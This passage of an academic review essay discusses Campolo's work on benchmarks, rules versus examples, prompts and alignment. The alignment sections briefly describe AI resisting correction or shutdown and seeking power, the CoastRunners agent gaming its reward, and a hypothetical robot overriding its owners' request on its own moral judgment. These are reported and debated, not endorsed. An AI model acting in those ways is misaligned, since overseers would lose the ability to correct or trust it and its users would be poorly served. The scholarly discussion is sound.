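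A bigger limit for readers interested in present AI is that the technical history stops in the late 1990s. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts, often without a single correct output to compare them with. Campolo's question about who chooses the task still applies, but his definition of error as a distance from a known answer fits this training less well.

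### Benchmarks and the common task framework

During training, a model's builders use the loss to check whether it is improving, while benchmarks let everyone else compare it with other models. In the short commentary *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) asks how this constant comparison affects researchers' sense of progress. He calls his answers hypotheses, and he relies on published papers and talks rather than interviews or archives.

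The linguist Mark Liberman named the basic arrangement behind benchmarks the common task framework. Researchers agree on a prediction task and share a public dataset, the organizers hold back some of the data as a test set, and a program scores every entry. For example, each team building a spam filter might train it on 8,000 marked messages, and the program would score it on 2,000 messages that no team had seen. The state of the art, or SOTA, is the best score so far.

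Liberman traces the framework to a letter published in 1969 by John R. Pierce, a powerful research executive at Bell Labs, who dismissed speech recognition as the work of "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" and discouraged further funding. Over the next two decades the field adopted automatic scores, which at least gave funders numerical evidence of progress. This fits Porter's view that distrust from outsiders leads people to adopt numerical standards. The researchers disliked being ranked at first, but soon tested themselves at every opportunity. Liberman compares the cycle of training and testing to an addictive gambling game.

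Campolo calls the result "normalizing research". A field known for its feuds, such as the one between supporters of neural networks and supporters of hand-written logic, could put theory aside and compete on benchmark scores. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* provides better evidence of a similar effect, using interviews, archives and computational analysis covering 1956 to 2021. It found that benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large neural networks were unusually good at, while their opacity made them harder to judge in other ways. Progress was very fast, but researchers had less reason to explore alternatives.

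Campolo's second hypothesis is about time. He notes that SOTA refers only to the latest in a series of best results, not to a final goal. When models get close to the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers design a harder one. They expect more improvements of the same kind, which Campolo calls "extrapolation". He connects this to presentism, the historian François Hartog's term for an experience of time in which only the immediate present counts.

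ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this idea. It is a set of game-like environments that a player has to figure out without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that humans could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1%.

Benchmarks have succeeded one another much as Campolo describes. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By early 2026 the best models scored well over half, and in March the designers released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3. But scores did not improve steadily or predictably. Extending the May 2025 scores in a straight line would not have predicted the results less than a year later. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, a forecaster had more reason to expect another such jump than a slow climb from under 1%. The present is also not the only reference point, since the designers measure models against people and named the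 benchmark after artificial general intelligence, a future goal. Campolo says that benchmarking exists alongside such hopes, but here they are part of the benchmark itself.

His account of how benchmarks settle disputes also depends on the field agreeing which ones matter. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Baack and colleagues cite Campolo on benchmarking culture, but they conclude that companies use the scores largely to present their products favorably. Their data come from one year of announcements, so they can't show whether companies used to agree more, and developers may run many of the same tests in private. Still, benchmarks settle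 few disputes when each company chooses its own. The paper also partly answers Campolo's question about who chooses the tasks, reporting that 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors work in industry and 39% in academia.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt tries to explain why benchmarks worked so well for so long. He accepts nearly all the usual criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians said to lock test sets away, but researchers put them online and reused them for years, which should have made the results unreliable. The exact scores were unreliable, since a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the rankings were much more reliable. Models that did well on ImageNet, the main image recognition benchmark of the 2010s, also did well elsewhere.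 When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that was deliberately different from ImageNet, the designs ranked in the same order.

This is the best defence of benchmarks, and Campolo does not adequately answer it in his commentary. He says researchers accepted the rankings because they reduced conflict and gave quick feedback, but Hardt's evidence suggests that researchers also accepted them because the rankings were correct.

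Hardt doubts that this will last. Language models train on so much of the internet that one may score higher only because it saw more material like the test, though researchers can correct for this by preparing every model in the same way first. Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, because adding other models can reverse the order of two models that haven't changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three and so has the better average rank. Two new models then place below both on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third, where B leads. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, averaging 2, while B's remain 2, 2 and 1, averaging 1.67, which puts B ahead of A.

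## Close readings of machine learning and alignment, 2023–2025

Campolo used technical papers as historical sources in his work on error and benchmarks. Between 2023 and 2025, he wrote five articles on the technical literature itself, each with Amoore's group or with Schwerzmann.

### How to read a computer science paper

Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning, meaning making*, argue that social scientists should read machine learning papers and textbooks closely, because these texts help determine what the field accepts as knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, recalled that referees used to reject work on neural networks almost automatically, and LeCun said that Hinton and a co-author once had to describe a network in code words. An outsider who reads such papers can see choices that are no longer visible once a welfare office is using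 the software.

Amoore and colleagues look for passages in which authors hesitate, change direction or mention a path they did not take. In a 2014 paper, for example, Hinton describes how the search for a way to train one kind of network, the Boltzmann machine, accidentally produced a better way to train another. They also answer objections they often hear from computer scientists. When asked "do you understand it?", they reply that no reader fully masters any text. When some computer scientists tell them that a word like "bias" simply means something else in machine learning, they reply that its technical meaning is less settled than this suggests.

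Two of Amoore and colleagues' own readings show the risks. The first is of an exercise in François Chollet's deep learning textbook. Chollet shuffles the labels on handwritten digits, so that a picture of a five may be labeled "three", and shows that a network can still learn to reproduce the labels. Amoore and colleagues connect this power to "fit anything" with the promise that machine learning can solve political problems of every kind. But a network trained on shuffled labels has only memorized its training examples and can only guess at new ones, which is why Chollet goes on to ask how networks ever generalize.

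They also write that deciding how to set a network's initial weights means deciding what matters. Initial weights are usually random numbers, and in the procedure Hinton describes, the network learns them from unlabelled data. The argument depends on a pun on "weight". A reader can find the choices in a paper through close reading, but needs technical knowledge to tell which of them had consequences.

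### From rules to examples

Machine learning researchers often say that their models "learn from examples", and many blame the failures of earlier AI on too many hand-written rules. Campolo and Schwerzmann explain in a blog post, *The ethics of examples in machine learning* (2023), that such remarks were the starting point for their paper *From rules to examples* (2023). In the paper, they ask how being governed by examples differs from being governed by rules. They use "example" to mean data that somebody has prepared so that a model can learn a norm from it, and they describe three ways of preparing it: labelling, feature engineering and scaling.

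A filter that removes insults from an online forum illustrates the difference. A rule-based filter might remove any post that contains both "you" and a word from a programmer's list of forty insults. It would remove "you idiot" but keep "I felt like an idiot". It would also keep "you have the brains of a houseplant", because none of those words are on the list. Whoever writes the list sets the norm, and a user whose post is removed can ask which word caused it and argue that the word should not be on the list.

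Suppose the forum instead trains a filter on 10,000 old posts. Three people label each post "remove" or "keep", and the majority decides. The norm the filter learns now depends on their instructions, their own sense of what is insulting, and the vote, which gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict. It also depends on how the question is worded. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to say that something had a factual feature than that it broke a rule. Models trained on the factual labels predicted too many violations, according to the University of Toronto. So a forum that asks "is this insulting?" will probably get a stricter filter than one that asks "does this break our rule against insults?"

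Feature engineering means choosing and transforming the information that a model receives. A filter that uses only word counts cannot distinguish a stranger's attack from a joke between friends. If the designer adds a feature for how often two users reply to each other, the filter can start to allow rude messages between friends, although nobody has written a rule about friendship.

Scaling means using much more data and a larger model. The forum could start from a language model already trained on a large part of the internet, which needs only a few hundred labelled posts. How the filter identifies insults then depends largely on text that nobody at the forum has read.

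Campolo and Schwerzmann call the resulting kind of authority "artificial naturalism". Because the posts are real, the filter's norm for what counts as an insult seems to have been found in them. But people collected, formatted and labelled the posts for this purpose, so the norm is also partly imposed. Campolo and Schwerzmann contrast this with Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials draw their authority from explicit rules, whereas a forum moderator using a trained filter has no such rule to quote.

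They accept that rules and examples coexist in practice. Even the trained filter needs a rule, because someone has to set the score, say 0.8, above which it removes posts. Users can also partly work out the norm that a trained filter applies by submitting a hundred pairs of posts that differ in one word, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and counting how many of each it removes. This takes more work than reading a list, and it shows what the filter does without explaining why.

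### World models and prompts

Amoore's group turned to large generative models in *A world model* (Amoore, Campolo and colleagues, 2024). In computer science, a world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict how its surroundings will behave. Amoore and colleagues argue that generative AI also shapes and limits what people can know about the world and do in it, including in politics. They examine the technology behind models such as BERT, which processes text, and CLIP, which matches images with captions. Their newest idea is "zero shot politics". A zero-shot task is one for which a model has had no specific training examples. CLIP can sort photographs into a newly typed category, such as "abandoned car". An authority that used it this way could start to police a category as soon as it thought of it, without the labelling stage at which outsiders might have looked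 for the norm being applied. This is a useful warning, but one cannot infer from a model's design that any government works this way.

*Politics of the Prompt* (2025), which Durham University lists under the subtitle "Government in the age of generative AI", shifts attention from how models are built to how people direct them. A prompt is the text a person gives a model to get a response. In their 2023 post, Campolo and Schwerzmann had already listed "prompts and commands" among the contrasts they wanted to explore. A command in an ordinary program has a fixed effect, while the effect of a prompt depends on what the model has learned. If one official asks a model to summarize an asylum claim and another asks it to summarize the claim's weaknesses, they will get different documents. Their choice of words can partly serve as a policy, even though neither has written a rule for deciding claims.

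### Four senses of alignment

In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) ask how alignment came to seem the obvious way to govern AI. Alignment is the effort to prevent the unwanted answers that a model will sometimes give if it accepts any prompt. They regard it as neither a technical necessity nor a mere cover for corporate interests, and they discuss four senses of the word.

The most technical sense of "alignment" comes from tasks such as machine translation. To turn "the red car" into "la voiture rouge", a model has to determine which English words matter for each French one, even though the word order differs. A mechanism called attention does this by giving each English word a weight. When the model produces "rouge", it might give "red" a weight of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 between "the" and "car". Researchers call this matching "alignment", and Schwerzmann and Campolo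 think the term's familiarity helped its ethical sense catch on.

This is the weakest part of their history, because they name no researcher who moved from one meaning to the other. They also identify Peter Senge's 1990 management book *The Fifth Discipline* as a forerunner. In that book, alignment means that team members come to share a vision. But they do not show that Stuart Russell, who wrote about "value alignment" in 2014, took the phrase from it.

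The other senses depend on a distinction between "is" normativity, the statistical patterns that a model learns from its training data, and "ought" normativity, the values that people state openly and try to train into the model. Although philosophers usually keep facts and norms apart, Schwerzmann and Campolo deliberately call the patterns normative because the data already carry the habits and prejudices of the people who wrote and selected them.

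In the second sense, alignment concerns how people judge the outputs of a pre-trained model, which has learned only to predict the next word. If a user asks where an obscure chemist was born, the model may name a plausible but wrong city. The answer fits the pattern of a biography, and it counts as a "hallucination" only because the user expected the truth. Schwerzmann and Campolo conclude that developers notice misbehaviour first and then choose values to correct it. That is a fair description of much engineering practice, though people already expected reference sources to be truthful before language models existed.

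The third sense is fine-tuning, further training that adapts the model to a particular use. Schwerzmann and Campolo's main case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, whom it had screened for their ability to spot sensitive content. The contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

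P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers A at 73%. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers. In simplified form, for a prompt x and an answer y, the training tries to maximize

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the size of a penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points.

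This formula fits Schwerzmann and Campolo's distinction well, though they do not discuss it. The reward reflects the contractors' judgements of what the model ought to say, and the penalty keeps the model close to the patterns it had already learned. The separation is imperfect, since by this stage the model has also learned from the contractors' own answers.

The values behind such rankings are usually some version of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed these values in 2021 because they were easy to remember and seemed to cover most of what the team wanted from an aligned AI. Schwerzmann and Campolo call this justification circular and the values minimal, since hardly anyone could object to them. They also criticize researchers for moving from what people prefer to what is right. The IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, traces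 a similar link between satisfying preferences and the good to several disciplines, including economics.

Developers have since published much longer statements of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, so "minimal" describes current practice less well. Schwerzmann and Campolo's claim that written principles still work through examples has held up better. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior* reports that the people who label training data often override what the written principles suggest, and that different models learn to rank the same values differently.

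### Existential risk

The fourth sense is the prevention of a catastrophe caused by AI far more capable than people. Schwerzmann and Campolo draw mainly on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument is that a superintelligent system could have almost any goal, and that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it achieve almost any goal. A small mistake in the goal could therefore be disastrous. Yudkowsky imagines a system built to make people smile that is kind to them at first but eventually re-engineers their brains.

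Schwerzmann and Campolo also describe how a tiny probability can outweigh everything else. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. They object that this reasoning neglects present problems such as climate change and the question of who has power over AI. They grant that the threat of extinction gives alignment a moral force that "harmlessness" lacks, but they argue that survival is still a minimal value that gives society nothing to strive for.

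They say they do not want to sort real harms from imagined ones, yet they repeatedly call the catastrophe speculative without examining whether the argument for it is sound. Their focus on tiny probabilities also overlooks many people who worry about AI. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten can think it urgent for the sake of people alive today, without estimating future happiness.

They conclude that alignment makes control the central problem of AI ethics and so weakens people's ability to decide how they want to live with AI. In their account, values become a means of keeping models predictable, and companies decide which behaviour is desirable. Because that decision looks technical, it never reaches democratic debate.

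In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues criticise the same training method on more practical grounds. They point out that Anthropic's researchers mostly let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and that the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful. They also cite experiments in which raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. They conclude that human feedback is deeply insufficient for safety, which also depends on the institutions and settings in which people use a model. They therefore want safety work to cover more, whereas Schwerzmann and Campolo distrust control as the main aim. Better labelling would address some of the practical complaints, but companies would still choose the values.

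### The case for control

People who work on alignment can reply that control has to come first. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith prioritizes avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power and resist correction or shutdown. He argues that people who managed this would have safe, superintelligent help with more demanding goals. Political decisions about AI also depend on control, since a parliament's vote to change how a model behaves achieves nothing if the developers cannot make the model comply.

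Schwerzmann and Campolo mention one real case of the problem, an AI player that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the course. A chatbot trained on a reward model could fail in the same way, following publicly chosen values only as far as doing so raised its score. The CoastRunners case was harmless, but it shows that the difficulty of controlling AI does not come only from how alignment researchers talk about it.

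Some alignment researchers also treat the choice of values as a public matter. Schwerzmann and Campolo quote a sentence by Iason Gabriel of DeepMind as an example of the field's tautologies, but in the same article Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) directly challenges the reliance on preferences and calls for all relevant stakeholders to negotiate the standards for AI systems. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the results. The experiment was small, and the organizers decided how to turn the votes into training material, but it does not fit the claim that alignment shuts out public debate.

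In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (2025) shows why such debate would be needed even if everyone agreed about morality. Baum imagines a family with a robot that follows a moral theory everyone accepts. They send it out to do the shopping and it never comes back, because the theory requires it to help the world's poorest people instead. Someone still has to decide when a robot should do what its owner asks. Baum therefore separates safety, ethics and law as aims of alignment, and asks whether a system answers to an individual or a group.

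None of this settles who should control AI systems, and Schwerzmann and Campolo's criticism is strongest on that question. A perfectly obedient system gives more power to whoever can instruct it. Michael Nielsen (2025), who takes the danger of extinction seriously, raises a related worry in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, whether or not the system escapes control. He adds that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds up progress towards those capabilities.
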